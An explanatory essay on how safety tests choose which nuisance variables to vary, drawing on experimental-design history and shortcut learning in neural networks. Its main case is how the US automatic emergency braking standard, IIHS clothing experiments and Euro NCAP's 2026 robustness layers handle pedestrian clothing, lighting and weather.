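# Who decides which nuisance variables a safety test must vary

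## Nuisance variables, shortcuts and what a tester can do about them

A safety test puts a product through a set task under chosen conditions and records whether it behaves as it should. In a test of automatic emergency braking (AEB), a system that brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision, a car drives along a track towards a dummy pedestrian and engineers note whether it stops in time. The test's designer must first decide what the dummy wears, and whether to test a dark coat as well as a pale one. The designer also chooses the light (noon, dusk, or night with or without street lamps), the weather (clear, foggy or rainy) and whether the road is dry or wet. Other conditions may not occur to the designer, such as an umbrella in the dummy's hand or a parked van behind it. No test can cover every condition. The US federal braking standard sets its test conditions in a public rule,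 while a company that tests its own car can choose quite different ones.

A *nuisance variable* is a condition that can change in use but should not change the correct behaviour. For example, a car should brake for a pedestrian whether their coat is black or white. A *factor* is a condition that a test can set, such as lighting, and a *level* is one of its values, such as dark, dusk or day. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of conditions, or of combinations of conditions, that a test has tried. If the designer lists three kinds of clothing, three of light, two road surfaces and three kinds of weather, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, and a test that runs two of them has covered under 4 per cent of the list. Testers also use less demanding measures, for instance requiring only that every pair of levels from different factors appear together in some run. Coverage does not account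 for conditions missing from the list, such as whether the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella.

A *shortcut* is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted the right answer in training, but that stops predicting it when conditions change. For example, a pedestrian detector would be relying on a shortcut if it had learned to look for the white stripes of a crossing.

### What ought not to matter

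The word "nuisance" comes from the statistics of experiments, where it means something slightly different. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook for engineers, defines nuisance factors as those that may affect the measured result but are not of primary interest, such as the operator, the time of day or the room temperature. That definition depends on what the experimenter wants to know, whereas in a safety test, calling a variable a nuisance is a claim about what the product should do. Whoever lists clothing as a nuisance variable has decided that a car should brake the same way for everyone, whatever they are wearing. Few people would dispute that. Road surface is a harder case, because a wet road should not change the decision to brake but does change any car's stopping distance.

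Data alone cannot determine which variables are nuisances, because that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a shortcut in terms of a task and the set of features relevant to it. A correlation between the right answer and any feature outside that set is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper's example is a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and if the task is to judge the bird by its body, the background is spurious. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat instead, the background would be relevant and the bird's body would be spurious.

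Evaluators can disagree about whether dialect is a nuisance variable. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a painkiller in the dialect of the region where they grew up. One evaluator treats the dialect as noise, rewrites the question in the standard language and counts any difference between the two answers as a fault. Another would mark down a model for giving identical answers, because the dialect suggests which country's brand names and emergency number apply, and perhaps which wording the user will find easiest to follow. Both have a point, and they can partly resolve this by agreeing that the maximum dose should stay the same but the emergency number may change. They still have to make that judgement for each part of the answer, though. Dialect also hints at class and ethnic group, and people disagree about whether a model should infer anything from those.

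### Four ways to treat a nuisance variable

Once a variable is on the list, a tester can hold it fixed, vary it over set levels, draw it at random, or sample it from real use.

Holding a nuisance variable fixed makes for a fair comparison. If two cars meet the same dummy on the same track at noon, the difference in their results comes from the cars, but any claim beyond that dummy and that time of day needs other support. Fixing conditions also doesn't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same result. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* recounts an experiment by Crabbe and colleagues, who ran the same behavioural tests on mice in three laboratories and standardised everything they could think of, including the supplier, the shipping date and the kind of gloves the experimenters wore. The mice still behaved quite differently across sites. Some researchers speak of a "standardization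 fallacy", meaning that the more strictly each laboratory controls its own conditions, the more its results may be peculiar to that laboratory. The evidence is mixed. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* found treatment effects that depended on the laboratory despite a shared protocol, but it also cites work on drugs in mice in which a shared protocol did bring laboratories closer together.

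The classic method for varying a nuisance over set levels comes from farming. Ronald Fisher, a statistician who joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in England in 1919, wanted to compare crop treatments on land of uneven fertility. *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* (Fisher, 1932) describes a 1910 trial in which two researchers chose an acre of wheat for its apparent uniformity, treated it all alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Yields still ranged from about 27 to 37 bushels per acre. Fisher's remedy was to divide the land into blocks and put every treatment once into every block, so that a rich or poor block raises or lowers the yields of all treatments equally.

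NIST works through the same idea with a furnace. Engineers want to compare four dosages of a material that they implant in silicon wafers, but no two furnace runs are alike and each run has room for only a few test wafers. So they put one wafer of each dosage into each of three runs, twelve wafers in all. The model for dosage *i* in run *j* is

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Tᵢ + Bⱼ + random error,

where μ is the overall mean, Tᵢ the effect of the dosage and Bⱼ the effect of the run. Average the three wafers of one dosage, do the same for another dosage and subtract. The mean μ and the run effects appear in both averages and cancel, which leaves the difference between the dosages plus some error.

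The cancelling works because the model has no term for an interaction between dosage and run, in which a dosage does well in one run and badly in another. With one wafer in each cell, any such interaction is counted as error. A semiconductor engineer may be able to accept that. In a braking test, the interaction is most of what the tester wants to find, since a car that beats its rival by day may fail to detect the dummy at night. A tester who varies the light therefore has to report day and night results separately as well as together. The conclusion then covers more conditions than one from a test run only at noon. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, wrote that a conclusion has "a wider inductive basis" when the experimenter has let the other factors vary than after any amount of work with those factors held constant.

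In the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi's scheme for "robust design", engineers deliberately vary nuisance variables, called *noise factors*, that stand for the changing conditions of manufacture or use. They then look for the product settings under which performance varies least. *Noise Factors, Dispersion Effects and Robust Design* (1998) showed that this can greatly raise the chance of finding which design choices affect the variation, provided that the analysis models the noise factors explicitly. But finding the best settings depends on the noise in the laboratory being representative of the noise in operation, as Litko's *Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Parameter Design Experiments* (2005) points out. Engineers seldom know how conditions are distributed in the field, and they often choose the levels of the noise factors for convenience, which can make a small effect look important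 and hide a large one.

Testers can randomize the variables they cannot arrange in blocks. NIST's rule is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot", which Pashley, in *To block or not to block, that is the question*, notes is usually credited to the statistician George Box. Fisher assigned treatments to the plots within each block by lot. The remaining variation in the soil then could not systematically favour one treatment, so the scatter in the results gave a valid estimate of the error. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he complained that experimenters had confused making the error small with knowing how large it is. A tester who draws the hour of each run by lot can likewise put a margin of error on the failure rate. A random draw can still produce a poor layout, such as one that puts every dark coat at noon. Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field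 Experiments*, recounts that when a colleague asked Fisher what to do if the draw produced a suspiciously regular layout, Fisher thought he would draw again.

The margin of error applies only to the range of conditions from which the draws came. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, finds a gap in Fisher's reasoning on this point. In his 1926 paper, Fisher estimates that a farmer would need about 500 years of records to judge directly whether one year's difference in yield was unusual, but only ten years with the theory of errors, and none with proper randomisation. The last step assumes that yields vary as much between plots in one season as they do between years, and Speed points out that the variation between plots is often far smaller. Similarly, a hundred braking runs at random hours on one desert track don't show how well the brakes work in sleet.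 The solution in agriculture, which Piepho traces to Fisher's later book, is to repeat the trial in many environments and judge the difference between treatments against how much that difference varies from place to place.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as well as people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the rule that one may generalise only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Brunswik accused fellow psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people carefully but not the situations they put them in. In studies of how well people judge character, Hammond writes, experimenters would recruit up to several hundred judges and then all too often show them only one person to judge. A laboratory that tests fifty car models against one dummy makes the same mistake, because it has sampled cars but not pedestrians.

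Brunswik tried the alternative in 1944. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, 180 times in all. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly but, in a remark that Hoffrage and Hertwig quote, thought it more varied than any laboratory design could be. It also preserved the way conditions occur together in daily life. A full grid of factors gives every combination equal weight, even those that cannot occur, such as rain on a dry road, which is among the 54 braking conditions above.

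Unlike the other treatments, a sample from real use lets a tester estimate how often the product will fail in service. Brunswik argued in 1956 that ordinary sampling statistics then let one generalise the degree of success, including the occasional major failures, to the whole environment (reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022). But rare failures need large samples. If a fault shows in one situation in a thousand, a sample of 180 has about a five in six chance of missing it. Possible causes also still occur together, as dark coats, wet roads and early dusk do in winter, and Brunswik had to rely on statistics after the event to separate them.

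According to Hammond, experimental psychologists objected that nobody can sample situations and that they had no wish to generalise beyond the laboratory anyway. Hammond expected recordings and simulation to weaken the first objection but saw an impasse over the second. A safety tester cannot make the second objection, because the results of a braking test must apply to real roads. Sampling is still difficult, though. Hammond's answer is that the sampler must first specify which variables matter, using a theory of which ones would change the result if ignored. So someone has to choose the variables even when the test conditions are sampled from the world.

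### How a shortcut gets past a test

All of this applies to any product, but trained models add a difficulty. The standard account of it is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

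Nothing in training discouraged this, because training reduces wrong answers on labelled examples, and a label gives the answer without the reason. If an easy feature predicts the label, the usual procedure tends to find it first and, as Geirhos and colleagues note, encourages the network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Steinmann and colleagues add that a shortcut can predict labels in the training data better than the relevant features when those features are noisier. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between cows and grass. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps.

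A bigger test does not help either. Developers commonly shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. If a rule that goes by shape and a rule that goes by location give the same answer on every picture that distribution can produce, they get the same score on every test drawn from it, however large. In practice the two rules seldom match perfectly, since some cows do stand on beaches. But if those cows make up 2 per cent of the cow pictures, a model that relies on grass loses about two percentage points of accuracy on cows, and few people would investigate a drop that small.

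To tell the rules apart, a tester has to change something on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the size of the shapes would expose a network that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars, but not the one that went by location. Each variation rules out the shortcuts that depend on the thing varied, and researchers have offered both experiments and proofs on whether it can do more.

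The difficult shortcuts are those that nobody thought to list. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story they heard from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters had not thought about odour, and once they controlled for it, the ability vanished. Geirhos and colleagues also want a good test to be one that most current models struggle with, so testers have to change the test as the models change, which is easier for some testers than for others.

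### Who chooses

A legislature can require a test and name what it must cover, but it usually leaves the details to others. A regulator writes those details into a binding rule, and products that do not meet it cannot lawfully be sold. A consumer rating body such as Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to cars in Europe, cannot keep a car off the market, but it can publish a poor score and revise its tests without waiting for a new law. A standards committee, on which the industry usually has many seats, publishes methods that become binding only when a law or contract refers to them. The developer decides which further tests to run on its own product and, where no rule governs this, whether anyone else sees the results. It also chooses the training data, so it can deal with a shortcut before any outsider tests the model.

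## Clothing and darkness in the US automatic braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 is the US rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 for new cars, vans, pickups and buses with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). On a test track, the vehicle must warn the driver and then brake without touching a dummy car ahead or a dummy pedestrian. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and NHTSA has proposed giving them until 2031.

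Congress ordered a braking rule in 2021, but only for vehicles and objects in the car's path. NHTSA added pedestrians using its general powers under a 1966 law, which requires a standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains NHTSA's rule and a preamble explaining it at length. The agency expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen about 24,300 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million, mostly for better software.

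### What "any" means

In the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* has the tester drive toward a crossing pedestrian at "any" speed between 10 and 60 km/h. Section 571.4 of the same regulations says that "any" before a range of values means the whole range, and that NHTSA may test at whichever value it chooses. Carmakers in the US certify their own cars, and NHTSA later buys some of them to check. Since a carmaker can't know which speed the agency will choose, it has to build a car that stops at every speed in the range. NHTSA therefore gets wide coverage from a few runs, provided that it tests often enough for carmakers to worry about which speed it will pick.

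Testing at a range of speeds also catches faults that a single speed would miss. In 2023 NHTSA tried its pedestrian tests on six new cars, and some hit the dummy at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. Those cars might have passed a test run only at 40 km/h.

The standard treats many other conditions the same way. The air temperature can be anything from 0 to 40 °C, and the fuel tank or battery can be anywhere from 5 per cent full to completely full. The road near the car's path may have no painted lines, one or two, in any colour. Cruise control and the collision warning can be in any setting the driver could select. The controlled part of a pedestrian run starts four seconds before the expected impact. If the pedestrian is crossing and the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the car is then about 67 metres from the point of impact. Before that, the tester may drive the car anywhere,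 at any speed and for any length of time.

The same freedom applies to regenerative braking, in which an electric car slows down by using its motor as a generator. NHTSA drove a BMW iX at a stationary dummy car with this feature at its lowest setting, five times at 10 km/h and five times at 50 km/h. The BMW hit the dummy car twice, once at 49.4 km/h, so it had hardly braked. At the highest setting, it stopped in time in all ten runs. Two collisions against none could easily be chance, and NHTSA concluded only that the stronger setting helped slightly. But a carmaker can't ask for the setting that suits its car, and the standard doesn't allow for an occasional failure.

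For pedestrians, the standard combines six situations with up to three kinds of light: daylight, darkness with low-beam headlamps, and darkness with high beams.

| What the dummy does | Point of impact | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | 25% | 10–60 | Day only |
| Adult walks across from the right | 50% | 10–60 | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult runs across from the left | 50% | 10–60 | Day only |
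| Child crosses from behind two parked cars | 50% | 10–50 | Day only |
| Adult stands with back to the car | 25% | 10–55 | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walks ahead, away from the car | 25% | 10–65 | Day, low beams, high beams |

The point of impact is how far across the car's front the dummy would be if the car did not brake. At 25 per cent, a dummy walking in from the right at 5 km/h has been in the path of a 1.8-metre-wide car for about a third of a second less than at 50 per cent, so the system has less time to react.

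The standard includes 12 of the 18 possible combinations of six situations and three kinds of light. The missing six are the night versions of the late crossing, the run from the left and the hidden child. The regulator may demand only what is practicable, and the test results suggest why it would leave out two of these situations at night. Even in daylight, only three of the six cars avoided the dummy up to the top speed in the late crossing, and only three with the hidden child. Children under ten also accounted for only 68 of the 4,069 recorded deaths of pedestrians hit by the fronts of cars and light trucks in the US in 2019. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, wanted the child dummy in daytime tests only.

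### Rain, clutter and street lamps

The standard rules out testing in rain, fog or smoke. The track must be dry, even and nearly level, with a fixed, high level of grip. The tester may not drive towards a low sun or moon, or under a bridge or an overhead sign. Apart from the parked cars in the child's test, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, which excludes most city streets.

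NHTSA's crash figures give some idea of how much this matters. In 2019, 72 per cent of the fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck the vehicle ahead happened in clear weather and 14 per cent under cloud, so at most about one in seven happened in rain, snow or fog. On a wet road, a tester would also have to work out how soon a good system could have stopped the car.

These limits also apply outside the track tests. The 2023 draft would have required the brakes to work at any speed above 10 km/h. The final rule clarified that they need to work only in the environmental conditions of the tests, so a system that does nothing in fog complies. NHTSA also said that the dashboard malfunction warning concerns the state of the car, not surrounding conditions such as a slippery road.

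The standard also leaves a gap between daylight and darkness. It defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, which an overcast day easily reaches, and darkness as 0.2 lux or less, about what a bright moon gives. It therefore doesn't test at dusk or on streets with working lamps. Yet 1,621 of the 4,069 deaths, or 40 per cent, happened in the dark on lit roads, compared with 1,464 in the dark on unlit roads and 767 in daylight.

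One defence of this is that an unlit road is the harder case, so a car that copes there will cope under street lamps. NHTSA's own results partly support this, because the cars failed most in darkness. In daylight, all six avoided the standing dummy up to 55 km/h, the top speed for that test. In the dark on low beams, one avoided it only up to 20 km/h and another only up to 30. When the dummy walked ahead of the car, one car on low beams hit it at every speed tried, two more avoided it only up to 40 km/h, and just one avoided it up to the full 65. With high beams, four of the six avoided it up to 65, but the car that had hit it at every speed still did. However, a condition that looks easier may not always be easier for the machine, and NHTSA did not report runs under street lamps.

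The standard requires only daylight tests with dummy cars, although 43 per cent of the fatal rear-end crashes happened in the dark. That omission looks safer because NHTSA also drove the six cars at a stationary dummy car at night and got largely the same results as by day. The likely reason is that a car is a large radar target with reflectors on the back, while a pedestrian in dark clothes is much harder to detect.

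Only one of the six cars avoided the pedestrian in every test at every speed. NHTSA drew attention to that car, which shows that a car already on sale can meet the requirements. The agency also accepted that most cars did not yet meet them all. It kept the hardest night tests but gave carmakers more time. The draft had allowed three years for most of the requirements and four for the more demanding tests in darkness, and the final rule allowed five years for everything.

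### Who dressed the dummy

The text of Standard 127 doesn't mention clothes. It calls for a "pedestrian test mannequin" and refers to part 596 of the federal regulations, which describes test devices. Part 596 relies on ISO 19206-2:2018, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specification for pedestrian dummies. Under these documents, the dummy wears a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes. It comes in two sizes, a man of average build and a child of six or seven.

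A subcommittee of ISO's technical committee for road vehicles is responsible for the ISO specification. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from industry, test laboratories and government. ISO publishes the names of the participating countries but not of the experts, so an outsider can't easily find out who chose a black shirt, or why.

NHTSA adopted the ISO dummy because laboratories already owned it, it had more research behind it than a rival design from the engineering society SAE, and using it kept the US in line with United Nations rules and Euro NCAP. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research and rating body that US insurers fund, also dresses its standard dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Using the same outfit makes results easier to compare, but it also means that a system that happens to work well on that outfit will do well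 in several organizations' tests.

Some commenters on the draft wanted more variety. Luminar, which makes laser sensors for cars, objected to the combination of white face, black shirt and blue trousers. NHTSA replied that it lacked "the body of knowledge necessary to objectively specify clothing" other than the shirt and trousers in the draft. It encouraged carmakers to design systems that detect people in clothes of various colours, but did not require them to.

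The agency went further on skin colour. ISO's pedestrian specification has no skin colours, so NHTSA took them from the ISO specification for dummy cyclists, which gives a range from very dark to very light. Private citizens had written that people with dark skin were at particular risk. The agency agreed that sensors should detect every skin tone, but added that nobody had sent data showing that existing systems failed to do so. NHTSA thereby left it to members of the public to produce test results that they would have had great trouble getting.

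The legal demand for objective terms doesn't by itself explain why the standard specifies a single outfit, because the same standard lets NHTSA use lane markings of any colour and specifies skin as a range. Clothes are harder to specify. Two black shirts can look identical to a person but reflect infrared light quite differently, so a laboratory needs measured properties and not just the name of a colour. Researchers can measure fabrics, though, and a short list of measured outfits would be as objective as one outfit, but NHTSA didn't have such a list in 2024.

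Other requests failed for similar reasons. Safety groups asked for a dummy of a small woman, and NHTSA said it knew of no specification for one. Disability advocates asked for dummies in wheelchairs or with walking frames, and the agency replied that these needed more development. The tests also omit cyclists, even though NHTSA borrowed the skin of the cyclist dummy. However, IIHS told the agency that the evidence did not show that current systems were tuned only to the male dummy, which slightly lessens the concern about body size.

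NHTSA also considered varying the look of the vehicle ahead, and asked whether it should test with a list of real vehicles as well as the soft dummy car. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, suggested using the models that Americans register most often. Carmakers and suppliers objected that collisions would be dangerous and expensive and that results would differ between target vehicles. The American Automobile Association wanted the agency to reconsider using a dummy the size of a small car, given how many Americans now drive taller vehicles. NHTSA kept the ISO dummy here too. In practice, the agency varied an object's appearance only where a standards committee had already specified alternatives.

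### The reflective strips

Six months after NHTSA issued the rule, IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey published an experiment on clothing, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024). They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. An adult dummy crossed the road at night while each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h).

The dummy wore one of four outfits. One was all black, one was all white, and a third added a retroreflective jacket, which sends light back towards its source and so looks bright to a driver behind headlamps. The fourth was the black outfit with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. People recognise the movement of such strips as a person walking. The crossing had either no added light, or 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux from light towers. The cars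 used low beams in all twelve combinations of outfit and lighting, and high beams only with the all-black outfit on the unlit road.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports the average percentage cut in speed before the car reached the dummy. A cut of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time.

| Outfit and headlamps | Road lighting | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
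|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| White, low beams | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
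| Reflective strips, low beams | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The Subaru hit it once. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed under any lighting. Reflective clothing is meant to make pedestrians easier for human drivers to see, so a test designer could easily have left it off the list.

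The table also shows strong interactions between clothing and light. If their effects were independent, like those of dosage and furnace run in the NIST handbook's model, changing from black clothes to white would make the same difference at every light level. For the Honda, the change added nothing to the speed reduction on the unlit road, 86 percentage points at 10 lux and 23 at 20 lux. With white clothes, the car slowed less at 20 lux than at 10. The Mazda's speed reduction was greater with the reflective jacket than with black clothes by 23 points on the unlit road and 27 at 10 lux, but 22 points smaller at 20 lux. A tester who started with black clothes on an unlit road and changed only the clothing or only the light would have missed the Honda's 95 per cent speed reduction, which required both white clothes and 10 lux.

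These results weaken the argument that testing on an unlit road also covers lit ones. The Subaru stopped for the reflective strips on the unlit road, and its only collision came with the same strips at 10 lux, after it had slowed by more than 80 per cent. That collision was a single run, and the Honda's larger drop, from 95 to 62 per cent, also comes from few runs. Since one collision made up 2 per cent of the Subaru's total, it must have made between 40 and 65 runs, or three to five per combination on average. With so few runs, small differences in the table, such as the Mazda's 33 and 32 per cent for white clothes, mean nothing.

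Before 2024, IIHS rated pedestrian braking separately by day and by night. At night, the Honda CR-V had a good rating, "advanced", and the Forester had the highest, "superior". IIHS had not rated the CX-5. But in the clothing experiment, the CR-V on low beams hit a dummy in plain black on an unlit road without slowing. The dummy in the rating test wore blue trousers instead of black, which seems too small a difference to explain this result, and IIHS offers no explanation. At the least, a buyer could not have predicted from the rating how the car would respond to a pedestrian in different clothes, even very similar ones.

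It is unclear why the strips defeated two of the three systems. Kidd said that the moving strips probably confused the sensors. Kidd and Spivey write that the hardware may not be good enough, or that the detection software may be "too brittle" to cope with changes in how pedestrians look at night. The remedy depends on the cause. If bright reflections dazzle the camera, the system needs better hardware. If the software learned what pedestrians look like from pictures with few reflective strips, it relies on a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues describe, and more varied training might fix the problem.

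The Mazda slowed by more than half for the reflective jacket but not at all for the strips, so bright reflection alone did not stop it from detecting a person. This suggests that the problem was the strips' pattern, and so perhaps the software. The Honda slowed for neither, which is consistent with either cause. To separate the two, a tester could put the same strips on the dummy in a random arrangement, or keep its limbs still.

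The experiment was also limited to three models, one speed, one adult dummy and one direction of movement. The strips were on black clothes, while road workers mostly wear bright orange or yellow, and IIHS says the actual gear still has to be tested. Three models are too few to show how many cars on the road share the fault. The Subaru's results do show that 2023 technology could handle nearly all of these combinations.

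Standard 127 would deal with part of the problem. It requires a car travelling at 40 km/h on an unlit road with low beams to stop for a crossing adult in a black shirt and blue trousers. The Honda and the Mazda failed in almost exactly that situation, so both would need better night braking to comply. No one knows whether the improvement would extend to clothing with reflective strips, and the standard gives NHTSA no way to check.

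IIHS can change its tests more quickly than a regulator can, and its ratings now give more weight to performance at night. It made this change with good reason, because its earlier research found that pedestrian braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. But in January 2025, the dummies in its standard test still wore black shirts and blue trousers. Euro NCAP has also run clothing trials.

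### The deadline moves

After NHTSA issued the rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker petitioned it to reconsider. NHTSA clarified the text in November 2024 and kept the 2029 deadline. The new administration's freeze on regulations then delayed the effective date of those clarifications to 20 March 2025 (NHTSA, 2025).

The industry had meanwhile challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, dates the challenge to three days before the change of administration in January 2025. The Department of Transportation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the case while the department reviewed the standard. Nobody opposed the request, and the court granted it at the end of February. The department was still filing status reports in March 2026.

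On 24 November 2026 the agency announced a proposal to delay the deadline by two years, to September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The delay is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* implies that it is, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. The agency proposed the delay because preliminary tests of 2025 models found that cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said its administrator, Jonathan Morrison.

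Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group points out that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and finds the decision odd while the department is speeding up the approval of driverless vehicles. The 90 per cent figure doesn't rebut NHTSA's point, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail at night. But NHTSA's case also has a gap, since most pedestrian deaths happen in low light and at least one car passed all of the agency's pedestrian tests in 2023. Poor results from other models show that their makers have work to do, and a later deadline gives them less reason to do it soon.

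IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary 2016 pledge have now fitted automatic braking to nearly all the vehicles they sell in the US up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge covered low-speed braking for a vehicle ahead, but did not include pedestrians or darkness.

In its November proposal, NHTSA asks for data on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake for no reason. The changes it announced concern the deadline, tolerances for the test speed, and a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions, but not the dummy's clothes.

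## Euro NCAP's 2026 tests with varied conditions

Euro NCAP is a Belgium-based association whose members include governments and motoring clubs. It gives cars up to five stars, and although these ratings have no legal force, carmakers like to advertise good ones. Euro NCAP has tested automatic emergency braking since 2014 and assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025. In January 2026 it began adding *robustness layers*, which are predefined variations such as headlamp glare or roadside clutter, to its standard tests.

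Euro NCAP varied the conditions in its 2026 tests because carmakers had learned to prepare for the old ones. In the test where a car ahead brakes, for example, it used to run one combination of speeds and one alignment of the two cars, with two following distances and two rates of braking, so a carmaker could practise all four cases. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, says there was "a formula to get five stars and everyone knows how to do it". When his team made small changes, such as moving the car a little to one side or putting another car next to the target, the effect was "tremendous". He concluded that some carmakers were "sub-optimising" their systems for the tests, although others engineered for real roads.

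*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, the fuller account by Palao, Schram and colleagues, names no carmaker and contains no evidence of intent. A car can perform worse away from the test point for innocent reasons. For example, every car has less time to react if a pedestrian steps out later. But a traffic cone at the roadside doesn't reduce the time to react, so a car that stops without the cone and fails with it has a fault that the old test missed, whatever its maker intended.

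### Predictions and random draws

Crash avoidance is now one of four parts of the rating, each scored out of 100. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the rules for frontal collisions, which account for 60 of its points. Each scenario is a grid. The rows are the car's speeds, and the columns are usually the points on its front that would hit the target if it didn't brake. The *Standard Range* holds the basic cells, and the *Extended Range* holds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a glancing hit. The test with a braking car ahead now has 77 cells, from eleven speeds and seven points of impact, instead of the previous four cases.

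Of the 60 points, 48 go to the Standard Range, 6 to the Extended Range and 6 to robustness layers. The lane-departure tests follow roughly the same 80-10-10 split, while the low-speed tests have no layers yet. A car can earn layer points in a scenario only if it has at least half of the Standard Range points there, so a maker can't use layer points to make up for poor basic braking.

Before testing, the carmaker sends Euro NCAP a predicted colour for every cell. Green means no collision, and yellow, orange, brown and red stand for increasingly fast impacts. In a test at 60 km/h, brown means the car hits the target at 20 to 30 km/h, and red means anything faster. A green cell earns full marks, a brown cell earns a quarter of them, and a red cell earns nothing. The carmaker can support its predictions with simulations but doesn't have to.

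Euro NCAP then picks cells at random, usually three from the Standard Range and two from the Extended Range, and a laboratory runs the test for each. If the maker stated its predictions without supporting evidence and the tests confirm only one of the three Standard Range predictions, the maker gets no Standard Range points for that scenario.

Euro NCAP also draws one layer at random from those the maker claims its car can handle, and the laboratory adds it to the Standard Range runs. The draw includes only layers that change how the target moves or how a person drives the test car. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails, and the laboratory repeats the run without it. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, the maker loses that layer in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

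As with NHTSA's "any", the random choice lets a few runs represent many, but the penalty is much weaker than for breaking a federal standard. A maker that falsely claims a Euro NCAP layer and fails it once loses only the points for that layer, which it would not have earned by being honest. It can lose points it deserved only after a second failure. Because the laboratory tests one layer per scenario, a false claim has a good chance of going undetected.

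### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

In one scenario, an adult walks into the road from the kerb side. The grid combines six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, with five points of impact, by day and by night, for a total of 60 cells. The dummy follows the same ISO specification as NHTSA's. The daytime conditions are much like NHTSA's, with a dry track, no driving into the sun and nothing near the car's path that could disturb the sensors. At night the car uses low beams under street lamps, a condition the US standard leaves out.

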